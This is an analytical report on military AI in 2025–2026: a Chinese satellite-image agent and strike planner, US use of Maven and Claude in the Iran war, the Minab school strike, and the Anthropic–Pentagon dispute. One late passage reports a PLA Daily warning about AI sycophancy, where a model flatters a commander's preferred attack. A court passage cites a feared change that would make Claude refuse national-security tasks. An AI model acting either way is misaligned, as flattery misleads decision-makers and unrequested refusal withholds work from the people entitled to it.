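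So the system probably gets one answer sooner by using more computing power, which suits a commander who urgently needs to know about a single port. An organization with hundreds of ports to check might finish faster by running several old pipelines at once on the same chips, although the new system's higher success rate would offset much of that advantage.

The success rate is hard to interpret because the article doesn't define success or give the number of trials. If the researchers ran ten tasks each way, successes rose from seven to nine. Two equally reliable systems with 16 successes between them would differ by at least that much 58 percent of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 100 tasks each way, luck would produce a 20-point gap less than 1 percent of the time. Success may also mean only that the workflow ran to the end, which would be little evidence that the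 software identified the ships correctly.

A military user would care most about accuracy, and the article reports no comparison with human analysts. If software classified 95 percent of ships correctly in a port with 200 merchant ships and two warships, it would probably find both warships but also label about ten merchant ships as warships. Someone would then have to check a dozen ships to find the two warships, which could take longer than the 144 seconds the system saved.

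The importance of 144 seconds depends on whether the target is moving. A ship traveling at 30 knots covers about 2.2 kilometers in that time, which could matter to a missile crew. The measured time seems to include only the analysis, not the wait for a satellite to pass overhead and send down its images, which can be much longer.

Wang's team may have compared its software with a weak alternative. The article contrasts it with "traditional serial-processing systems" but doesn't identify the software that took 342 seconds. A fairer comparison would be with a conventional program that also runs subtasks in parallel. *From Commands to Cognition* (2026), a paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes its comparison more precisely. Its system uses a language model to plan how a satellite should monitor radio signals. The system completed every feasible task, compared with 88 percent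 for the best fixed schedule the researchers tried. It also used 9.7 percent less energy in tests with mixed instructions.

The Air Target Agent System appears to be a prototype. Nothing in Kong's article indicates that a PLA unit uses it, and Wang listed deployment in "larger-scale, real application scenarios" as future work, along with better fusion of different kinds of data and more complex tasks.

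### Finding ships and attacking them

Kong began with reports that the United States was using AI to automate targeting in the Iran war, from satellite images to the final choice of strikes. Kong then said that the Chinese system can analyze what it sees, draw conclusions and "act on them autonomously". The published evidence doesn't support the idea that the system attacks ships by itself, though a reader could easily get that impression from Kong's account.

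All the actions described in the article are steps in handling data. The software splits up a request, chooses algorithms, assigns computing power and recovers from faults. In the patent claims, the final output is the result of processing an image. Neither account includes a link to a weapon, a choice of munition or an order to fire. In the example of the missile truck under the trees, the system might find the truck and identify it as a launcher. Other software or people would have to rank it against other targets, plan the strike and approve it.

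The word "target" adds to the confusion because readers outside remote sensing will take it in the military sense. Qi and colleagues listed environmental monitoring, city planning and national defense among the uses of target analysis. A customs agency and a missile brigade could both use the same analysis of a port.

The system has military significance because a regularly updated list of ships and docks is good raw material for a target list. The article also mentions combining satellite data with information from drones, security cameras and people on the ground to reduce errors in "target screening". The patent claims cover only the processing of remote-sensing images, so combining these sources could be a separate feature or partly an ambition. More importantly, the article is clear that the software can run an analysis and repair it without a person, but it doesn't say whether an analyst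 must check the result before anyone acts on it. Wang's stated goal is a system that works autonomously and copes with new situations.

### Why the institute published

Kong, the journalist, called the paper China's "first step towards transparency", in contrast to the secrecy around American AI in the Iran war. The article does not attribute the phrase to any researcher or official. The description has some merit, since the paper explains a design and reports measurements that anyone who reads Chinese can examine.

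The comparison with American secrecy is still unfair, because it sets a Chinese research prototype against American systems in wartime use. The article mentions Western projects on AI and satellite images that are discussed openly, including Google Earth AI and programs at NASA and the European Space Agency. Civilian researchers in both countries publish methods, while both armed forces are far more guarded about what they use. The Chinese paper gives no information about which systems the PLA has, how well they perform or who must approve a target. It also contains no request for anything from Washington in return, so it falls well short of reciprocal transparency.

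The Air Target Agent System followed earlier published work on related systems. *RS-Agent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) described a language-model agent that automates remote-sensing tasks, and two of its seven authors worked at Wang's institute. *RINGMO-AGENT* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published in English, presented a model from the institute that reasons about images from several kinds of sensor and platform. By February 2026, the field was large enough for a Chinese radar journal to publish a 26-page survey, *A Survey on Earth Observation Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Yu and Xue, 2026).

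This history makes routine academic publication a more plausible explanation. In *Remote Sensing Intelligent Interpretation in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Qi, Mao and colleagues invited researchers worldwide to submit articles on intelligent agents for Earth observation by April 30, 2026, for a special issue of an open-access journal based outside China. Three of the six guest editors have the same names as inventors on the patent application, and a fourth listed an address at Duke University. People who considered their basic approach a military secret would be unlikely to run such a project.

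The patent application also suggests that the institute chose to disclose the work. Chinese law normally keeps an application unpublished for 18 months unless the applicant asks for earlier publication. This one appeared after three and a half months, so the institute presumably asked. The application also did not go through China's confidential procedure for inventions that bear on national security. The January filing date fits ordinary academic practice too, because inventors can lose the right to a patent if they publish their invention before filing.

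Routine publication doesn't explain the choice of journal very well. The institute's researchers could reach a large international audience in English, yet Wang's team chose a Chinese journal whose likely readers include PLA space officers. One possible reason is that the institute wanted the PLA's money or attention. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the PLA's many public requests for technology that can detect American naval assets. The institute also has experience selling its work. Qian's *China Unveils World's First 10 Billion Parameter Remote Sensing Foundation Model* reported that the institute had launched version 3.0 of its Kongtian Lingmou model at a new industry conference.

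The paper's language also resembles a sales pitch in places. Wang's team praised the system's "good practicability, stability and scalability", and every figure in the newspaper account shows an improvement. The South China Morning Post gave the story a second headline saying that China "touts" the system, a verb that suits advertising better than transparency. But researchers in every country often praise their own results in academic papers. A later PLA contract with the institute would be much stronger evidence that the paper was an advertisement.

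The least convincing explanation is that the paper was a signal to the United States, although the timing makes this somewhat plausible at first. In April, the month the paper appeared, Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post that *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, was urging the PLA to adopt AI faster. The newspaper described the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first in which AI was used at every stage of operations, from intelligence analysis to assessment. Wang's paper could be read as a response showing that China can do the same.

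The simplest version of this story cannot be right, because the institute filed its patent application in January, before the February school bombing in Iran that Kong mentioned and well before the commentary in *PLA Daily*. Someone could still have timed the paper's release for political effect, but a specialist journal in Chinese is a poor way to impress Washington, and many foreign readers learned of the paper only through a Hong Kong newspaper. The commentary was written for the PLA itself and presented American practice as something to learn from. A government that wanted to deter the United States would more likely have used an official spokesperson, a televised test or a parade.

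The paper was probably routine research whose authors welcomed the PLA as readers. If so, publishing it put little of what Green and Long call wartime value at risk, because a language model that calls on image-analysis tools was already a familiar design. The published account omits details that would help an enemy more, such as the training images and the kinds of ship that the software misses. Green and Long's theory recommends this approach of showing a system's speed while hiding its weaknesses. However, the account would also omit weaknesses if the researchers had never tested the system against camouflage, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

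### Reactions in the United States

On June 24, less than four weeks after Kong's article, the American military publication Air & Space Forces Magazine ran *Chinese AI Agents Could Challenge Air and Space Operations, Planning* (2026). The dates alone are weak evidence of a connection, although the headline seems to respond to Kong's article. The headline refers to Chinese agents in general and to "planning", which goes beyond anything the Air Target Agent System does. The Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, listed the article on its website with another from the same day, Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026), in which commanders discussed AI in the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. An event or study at the institute could explain both articles just as well as the Chinese paper could.

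Later warnings are even harder to trace to Wang's team. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that experts wanted the US military to work on countering enemy AI agents, which might be fast, reckless and subject to less oversight than American ones. The Air Target Agent System is an agent system, but the concern applies to any enemy's agents. A Chinese strike-planning system had also become public by then, and it was a more obvious reason for worry than the ship-counting software from Wang's team.

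In December, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Reagan National Defense Forum that China was adding AI to its targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined", according to Trevithick (2026) in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*. A kill web combines data from aircraft, ships, ground units and satellites so that any suitable weapon can strike a target. Rounds was describing the growth of that whole network over the past year. Software for reading satellite images would be useful in it, but his quoted remarks do not mention the Air Target Agent System.

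The paper does not seem to have prompted any American disclosure. There is no sign that the Pentagon released a comparable design, published test results for its own image-analysis agents or cited the Chinese system in announcing a program. The large 2027 budget request for AI and drones can't have been a reaction to Kong's article, because the Trump administration submitted it in April. There is also no sign that the paper made American agencies more secretive. They were already withholding most details of the AI in use against Iran.

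Of the four possible responses to a disclosure, "ignore" best fits what Washington did, and it had good reasons. Similar Chinese work had been available for two years, some of it in English, so little in the paper would surprise an analyst who followed the field. The paper also gave no evidence that China was ahead. The American military had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had used AI to help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). It had little need to match a prototype that analyzes a port in a little over three minutes. American intelligence agencies may have studied the paper closely and adjusted a classified program, but there is no public evidence that they did.

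## American use of AI in the 2026 Iran war, and what stayed classified

The American systems that Kong compared with the Chinese prototype had already been used in combat for weeks when Wang's paper appeared. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces used AI to sort intelligence and help choose targets. Officials confirmed these uses, but almost all further detail came from anonymous sources. Nobody has publicly established whether AI played any part in the war's deadliest reported strike, which destroyed a primary school on the first day.

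### What officials said and what others leaked

Official statements about AI were short and favorable. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a video on March 11, he said that "advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift data and cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", but he named no AI system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). After the initial strikes, he had credited AI planning with letting his forces engage targets at "the speed of thought", according to GovCIO's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*. His promise reveals little about human control, since an officer who approves a target after ten seconds has still made the final decision.

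Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a fuller official account on March 12 at a conference held by Palantir, the company that makes the Maven Smart System. According to the summary of his speech in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Stanley said that Maven combined sensor data, identified the American unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions. He said commanders who once had to consult "eight or nine systems" could now do all this in one program by clicking on a screen. Stanley was unlikely to discuss errors at the manufacturer's own conference.

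Outsiders know about Maven's language model mainly from leaks. Anonymous sources in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said the American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. As planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. The Air Force Times added, without naming a source, that Claude drafts legal justifications for strikes. These accounts don't make clear how much of the work Claude did and how much Maven's older software did.

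Press reports also attach different meanings to the figure of 1,000 targets. According to the Air Force Times, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the software generated hundreds of coordinates in that time. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. If the software generated only hundreds, many of the targets hit came from other sources. A former senior defense official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing targets for a possible war with Iran.

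Anthropic sued the government on March 9, and its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon had "reportedly" attacked Iran with the help of the company's tools. They cited news reports for this, so the filing doesn't independently confirm the leaks about the military's use of Claude in Iran. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

### The school in Minab

The school was Shajareh Tayyebeh, in the southern city of Minab. According to a reconstruction of the attack by the news agency AP (2026), staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children, so some parents were there when the missile hit. The building had once belonged to a neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Satellite images examined by the Post show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 and that the school had an outdoor play area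 by 2017.

By March 11, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. According to later leaks, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and subsequent reviews did not correct the entry. Twenty-five Democratic senators repeated this account in a July letter to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). The Decoder notes that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late.

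Commanders may also have been warned that their intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that critical databases carried such warnings. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, for "expediency" according to two sources. Both stories come from unnamed officials or unpublished findings. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible, but conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

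Published death tolls range from 157 to more than 200.

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, in AP | 157 to 168, including 123 children and 34 adults identified by name |
| Iranian state media, in AP | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian state media, in the Washington Post | at least 175 |
| Democratic senators' letter, from Senator Schiff's office | at least 175, including about 120 children |
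| Kong's article, in The Star | more than 200 children |

Airwars has the best-documented count because it spent months matching names to victims. Iranian state media's figure of 168 is the total in one account and the number of children in another, so a journalist or official may have misread it. Kong's figure is much higher than the others, and the article gives no source for it.

### Whether AI had a role in the strike

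Image-recognition software could have mistaken the school for a military building, but no published evidence suggests that it did. The wrong label was already on file in 2019. The former defense official who spoke to the Post cautioned against blaming Maven or generative AI and would have been surprised if the site had not been on an existing list. Officials who spoke to the New York Times for *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it a common kind of human error in wartime.

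A more plausible possibility is that Maven took the old entry from the database and ranked it with the rest. The Post's sources said that Maven did this kind of work for the campaign, but none said that it had handled the school. Klare, apparently relying on Centcom's preliminary assessment, wrote that the site had joined an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", but in the same article called AI's role in the strike unclear. Some accounts state without qualification that AI played a role. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

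AI could also have contributed indirectly, by producing targets faster than people could check them. If an analyst needs an hour to compare one target with recent images, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts a full eight-hour shift. But planners had weeks before the war to do this, and CNN's sources blamed hurried commanders. Commanders in earlier wars have rushed without AI. The target-vetting process that might have caught the error was optional, according to The Decoder, and it is unclear whether Centcom used it.

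Better software might have prevented the strike. The school had its own website, and some targeting experts want programs to compare target lists with public maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. On the public evidence, old data and poor checking are enough to explain the strike. Maven may also have played a role, but only the Pentagon has the records that could confirm that or rule it out.

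### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

Foreign governments could learn more about the U.S. military's use of commercial AI from the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic than from Centcom's briefings. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

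The later court case made the sequence of events public, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes those events from the judges' opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26, two days before the war began. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

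From this, a foreign intelligence analyst could conclude that the military had put a commercial language model into classified work and that the supplier's contract restricted its use there. The Pentagon also appeared to depend on the model, because it reportedly used Claude in the war while calling it a security risk, and allowed up to six months to remove it. The deadline suggests that replacement was difficult, although large organizations often allow that long for routine changes. Klare reported that the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role, so the analyst would also know to watch for a change of model.

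The Pentagon's legal defense revealed an official worry about any outside supplier, because a military that relies on a company's model has to trust the company as well as the software. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design so that the model would refuse national-security tasks.

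This disclosure was unplanned, since both sides were arguing over contract terms and neither was trying to inform Beijing. In Green and Long's terms, it probably put little wartime value at risk, because an enemy who knows that Claude helps rank targets still doesn't know how to get a missile launcher off the list. The dispute didn't reveal Claude's instructions, its error rate or how officers checked its answers.

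### Arguments for and against secrecy

The Pentagon has given little public explanation for withholding details of its targeting AI. When the Post asked whether AI had a role in the school strike, Centcom cited the pending investigation and didn't say that answering would endanger the technology. There is still a serious general case for secrecy, because an enemy who understands a targeting system can evade or deceive it.

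Performance figures could help an enemy avoid detection. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software may have improved since then, but an enemy who believed these figures would move its missile launchers under cloud, when Maven might find fewer than three in ten, rather than on clear days, when it might find six.

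Details of the safeguards could be just as useful to an enemy. If American software checked targets against public maps, Iran could label an arms depot as a clinic on those maps. Hegseth has accused Iran of firing missiles from schools and hospitals, though his office gave the Post no evidence. An enemy who knew American databases were years out of date could protect a headquarters by moving it and leaving the old building in place. China could use the same lessons in a later conflict.

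One argument against secrecy is that it limits accountability. Without the inquiry's findings, outsiders can't check Cooper's assurance about human decisions or tell whether anyone has fixed the database. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions and a need for reform. The Pentagon has been quicker in the past. After an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and described the operation in less than a month, as AP noted.

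Secrecy can also hurt the military that practices it. CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down" interviews with people involved in the strike, although the information might have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. One source complained that officers had restricted planning details that the services normally share to coordinate operations.

Allies also have reason to object to the secrecy. Israel denied any role in the school strike, and Israeli officials told the Post that the Americans hadn't discussed the target with them. But much of the wider target list came from Israeli intelligence, and without a published account Israel can't easily show that it didn't supply the bad data. Allies may give the United States less intelligence if they expect to share the blame for mistakes they can't examine.

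The two sets of arguments mostly concern different information. The Pentagon has good reason to hide Maven's blind spots, but much less reason to hide who approved the school as a target, whether anyone rechecked the building or whether Maven ranked it, because those details would hardly help an enemy. The partial disclosure that Holmes suggested for weapons would also suit a failure. The Pentagon could explain what went wrong and keep the software's technical details secret. The age of the target data is a harder case because publishing it could help an enemy, although leaks have already revealed it.

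### What Congress and the courts obtained

On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats, including Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and whether a human had then verified the target. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A general from outside Centcom had already submitted a first version of the report in April.

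In June, to pressure Hegseth, senators drafted a defense bill that would withhold three-quarters of his travel budget, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026) reported. The money would be released once the Pentagon delivered several overdue reports, including unredacted investigations of civilian harm, according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The pressure came from both parties. Mike Rounds, the Republican senator who later warned about China's targeting networks, told AP that Congress hadn't received enough information about the bombing.

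The July letter demanded both the full report and an unclassified version by July 20. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff the report would stay closed until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On October 20, nearly eight months after the strike, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and results would come "when the time comes", as RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026) reported.

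The courts got more information, but it was about contracts: Anthropic's terms, the dates of Hegseth's decisions and the Pentagon's reasons for excluding the company. The legal question was whether the government could treat a supplier this way, so judges didn't need to know how Claude had ranked targets in Iran. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

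Some critics thought a contract dispute was the wrong way to set limits on military AI. In a February letter about surveillance, Common Cause (2026), an American advocacy group, argued that adapting the law to new technology was Congress's job. Congress would struggle to do that without knowing what the technology had done in Iran.

### How China read the campaign

The Chinese government criticized the American campaign within two weeks. On March 11 a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defense ministry, about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death" weakened ethical restraints in war and risked a loss of control over the technology. He also compared the possible outcome to the film *The Terminator*, as Citizen Digital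 reported in *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*. The question drew partly on the Anthropic dispute. China was now using that dispute, which had begun over contract terms, in its diplomacy.

Jiang did not reject military AI itself. China Daily (2026) reported that Jiang demanded that all relevant weapon systems remain under human control, which is close to what Cooper said American forces were already doing. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* carried the Chinese text, in which Jiang also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony". Better human review of targets would not answer that objection, because it is about American power.

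The April commentary in *PLA Daily* described the war as evidence of AI's "strategic value", according to South China Morning Post headlines reposted by Loosley (2026) in *China’s military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a “turning point”*. It called the adoption of AI "inevitable" and necessary for an advantage in future wars. The newspaper's call for soldiers to catch up is compatible with the ministry's warning to foreigners about unrestricted military AI if the PLA keeps people in control. However, Chinese officials have given outsiders no better way to check this than American officials have.

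The commentary comes closest to "match" among the four possible responses to a disclosure, but it doesn't prove that the war changed Chinese plans. The PLA wanted targeting AI long before 2026, and newspaper editors may have used the war to promote an existing policy.

American secrecy could also lead China to misjudge how the United States uses AI. Kong's article included reports that the United States was automating even the final choice of strikes, while Cooper said people made that choice. If PLA planners believed the reports over Cooper, they would have a reason to automate the choice themselves, which is the spiral Scharre warned about. A newspaper article is poor evidence of what planners believe, and they may have better information from spies. But Cooper's assurance gives planners who believe the reports little reason to change their minds as long as the Pentagon won't explain how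 human review worked in even one disputed case.

Neither Chinese criticism nor the Air Target Agent System seems to have changed what Washington disclosed. Cooper's statement about human decisions came on the same day as Jiang's warning, which China Daily had reported by early morning in Washington, so it is barely possible that Cooper was responding to it. Pressure at home is a more likely explanation, because Senate Democrats had already demanded answers about the school, and the Anthropic dispute was in the news. The new details about American targeting came mostly from leaks and lawsuits.

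A disclosure in the American press may have made the Pentagon more secretive. In 2025, CNN reported on a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. CNN's sources said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat and, as of early July 2026, had not asked the agency for its usual in-depth review of the school strike. A US official disputed this and said the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. If CNN's sources are right, officials were hiding information mainly from the American public, and their secrecy had little to do with China.

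## China's 2025 parade and 2026 strike-planning system, and the response in Washington

Leaks and lawsuits revealed American use of AI in the Iran war, while China chose to show several of its own systems at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, on state television in August 2026 and at an airshow that December. American officials have since issued sharper warnings about Chinese military AI, but the best-known warnings do not mention these displays.

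### Uncrewed weapons in the parade

On September 3, 2025, the PLA marched through Beijing to mark 80 years since Japan's defeat in the Second World War. Trucks carried the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, along with four-legged robots, long torpedo-shaped uncrewed submarines, and jet-powered drones meant to accompany crewed fighters. Janes reported that nine new types of crewed aircraft flew overhead and took them as a sign that China was speeding up its modernization to meet a 2027 goal.

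The parade was good evidence that China had designed many kinds of uncrewed weapon, but it revealed little about the AI inside them. Unlike an aircraft in a flypast, which has to fly, a drone on a truck can be displayed without a working engine or software.

The GJ-11 drone had already appeared in a 2019 parade. Seven years later, the state broadcaster CCTV described its first live-fire attack in *攻击-11首次实弹攻击，首发命中！细节揭秘* (2026). The strike may have taken place some time before the broadcast, but the long gap suggests that a weapon shown in a parade isn't necessarily ready for use. CCTV credited the first-shot hit to close teamwork among the drone's operators on the ground, so the hit doesn't show that the GJ-11 can choose its own targets.

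### How the strike planner works

In early August 2026, CCTV revealed software that the air force calls an "intelligent strike planning system". Its developers work under Deng Jianping, a senior colonel who spent twenty years testing missiles in the Gobi Desert. CCTV News (2026) reported in *智能系统让规模打击分秒不差 支撑上百单元协同作战* that air force exercises now involve hundreds of targets and dozens of formations, too many for traditional methods of calculation.

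The system ranks targets, arranges the waves of an attack and divides the work among formations, according to *解放軍為協調大規模空襲推出新AI 自動排序攻擊目標、分配作戰任務* (Peng, 2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. It covers everything from choosing targets to assessing damage, but commanders make the final decision, so it is a decision-support system. It starts roughly where the Air Target Agent System stops. Once Wang's software had found the missile truck, Deng's would propose which aircraft should attack it, with which weapon and in which wave.

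A small invented example shows why this is hard. Two formations must attack a radar worth 10 points and a command post worth 8. The table gives each formation's chance of destroying each target.

| | Radar (10 points) | Command post (8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formation A | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| Formation B | 70 percent | 20 percent |

The obvious plan, sending the better formation to the more valuable target, has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.6. Swapping the two formations raises it to 0.7 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 13.4. A staff officer would spot this quickly, but ten formations can be paired with ten targets in 3.6 million ways, and twenty with twenty in more than two quintillion.

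Software doesn't have to try them all, because mathematicians have had an efficient method for this simple pairing problem since the 1950s, one that uses no machine learning. A real air operation is harder to plan because its parts depend on one another. For example, aircraft may have to wait for others to destroy a radar before they attack a target, and a tanker has to be in the right place at the right time (Łysoń, 2026, *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny*). If a mobile launcher moves or two aircraft are lost, part of the plan needs recalculating. Łysoń pointed out that outsiders don't know whether Deng's system does this with machine learning, older optimization methods, fixed rules or simulations, so they can learn little from the label "AI".

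According to CCTV News, the hardest part of the project was understanding the whole logic of the battlefield, where a mistake could decide who wins, rather than the code or the models. In the example, the enemy might have moved the radar and left a decoy in its place. The software would still correctly calculate the plan's score as 13.4, but the plan would be bad because Formation B would bomb the decoy and Formation A would fly to the command post within view of a working radar.

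### The evidence CCTV offered

CCTV News reported that the system had supported more than 100 tactical units in one large exercise, with strikes timed to the second, and that the air force already used it for several kinds of task. According to IT Home's *智能规划打击系统实弹测试首公开 展现精准打击能力* (2026), footage from the day before the exercise showed a missile launching on a remote operator's command, cruising at high altitude and hitting its target.

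A hit like this mainly tests the missile. A better test of the planner would be to give a human staff the same targets and deadline, compare the two plans, and count how often officers had to correct the software's plan. Łysoń noted that the system's planning speed, correction rate, advantage over an ordinary staff and performance against an enemy who tries to fool it are all unknown. The exercise is stronger evidence than the hit because coordinating 100 units is a real planning problem. But organizers usually know where the targets are, so a decoy like the one in the example would cause trouble only if they let an opposing force move and hide things.

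CCTV News also disclosed that a core module fell short of its standard in the first virtual test, fifteen days before the exercise, and that the requirements suddenly doubled. Deng's team hardly slept for a week. An engineer might worry that such extensive late repairs left little time for testing. Chinese viewers probably saw the episode as the low point in a story about dedication. Deng compared giving up on the project to deserting in wartime and said at the end that the years in the desert had not been wasted. The program was largely a tribute to an officer, broadcast around the PLA's anniversary on August 1, and its main audience was presumably Chinese.

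Whatever the motive, CCTV advertised the system's scale but withheld its methods and error rates, much as Green and Long would advise.

Before the broadcast, in November 2024, the state arms maker Norinco had promoted a similar "Intelligent Precision Strike System" at the Zhuhai airshow. In a later PLA exercise the system dispatched drones, tracked targets and drew up strike plans, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025). Norinco's own video showed it doing almost everything autonomously except giving the order to fire. In March 2026 *PLA Daily* publicized software that pairs tankers with the aircraft that need fuel, according to Malay Mail (2026). China's air force had first tried the software late in 2025, though the announcement looked like a response to the crash of an American tanker in the Middle East days earlier.

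### AI at the Zhuhai airshow

The next Zhuhai airshow opened for a week on December 7, 2026. According to *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026), it is China's largest arms showcase, particularly for export models. A state-owned manufacturer announced it would bring full-size, operational CH-7 and CH-9 combat drones.

The exhibit most relevant to military decision-making was an intelligence system from a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state defense company. It uses a language model and AI agents to process several kinds of data in near real time and give commanders a picture of the whole battlefield, according to Kang (2026), in *这届珠海航展，AI味有点浓*. The company promised that commanders would plan more deeply, judge more accurately and act earlier, but Kang reported no measurements supporting this. The air force's stand had a new section on AI and teams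 of uncrewed aircraft, with humanoid robots and virtual characters, according to People's Daily's *陆军、海军、空军多型装备集中亮相 第十六届中国航展看什么* (2026).

The counter-drone demonstrations may have been both the least glamorous AI-related displays and the easiest to test. Four organizations used real equipment to detect, take over, jam and shoot down real target drones. Spectators could at least see whether a target fell, but they had no comparable way to check claims that software improves judgment. Kang, whose article is otherwise enthusiastic about AI, conceded that algorithms still have to be shown to reduce false alarms and run reliably in use.

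### Confidence and worry in the Chinese press

On July 30, 2026, two days before the PLA's anniversary, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that the armed forces should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) quoted both phrases from the state news agency Xinhua. The air force was already using the strike-planning software, so the speech can't have prompted it, though it may have affected when CCTV chose to show it. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) placed the software after the speech, as if one had followed from the other.

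Seven weeks before the speech, *PLA Daily* had warned soldiers about AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. It called this a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, and traced the problem to training models on human feedback. If a commander who already favors an attack asks a model to assess it, the model might play down the enemy's defenses and leave out alternatives, making the commander more certain without being better informed.

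This danger applies more clearly to the language model shown at Zhuhai than to Deng's planner. If the planner relies on older optimization methods, it has no tendency to flatter anyone. It could still produce a similar result, because it would base its plans on whatever target values and enemy positions the commander's staff had entered.

Two days after the warning, the same newspaper published an essay, *探析未来战争作战体系效能跃升机理*, in which Zhang (2026) wrote that combat units were becoming more intelligent and could carry out reconnaissance and strikes autonomously. An American reader might conclude from this essay alone that the PLA trusts its machines, or from the warning alone that it does not.

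Looking at many articles helps somewhat. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords.

| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Asserting that a human commander has final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

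The assurances about commanders therefore grew a little faster than overall AI coverage, from the equivalent of about 5 percent of that coverage to about 6 percent. Lim cautioned that keyword counts measure only how often the newspaper frames a subject in a certain way. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, so the counts are evidence of an official position, not of what officers privately think.

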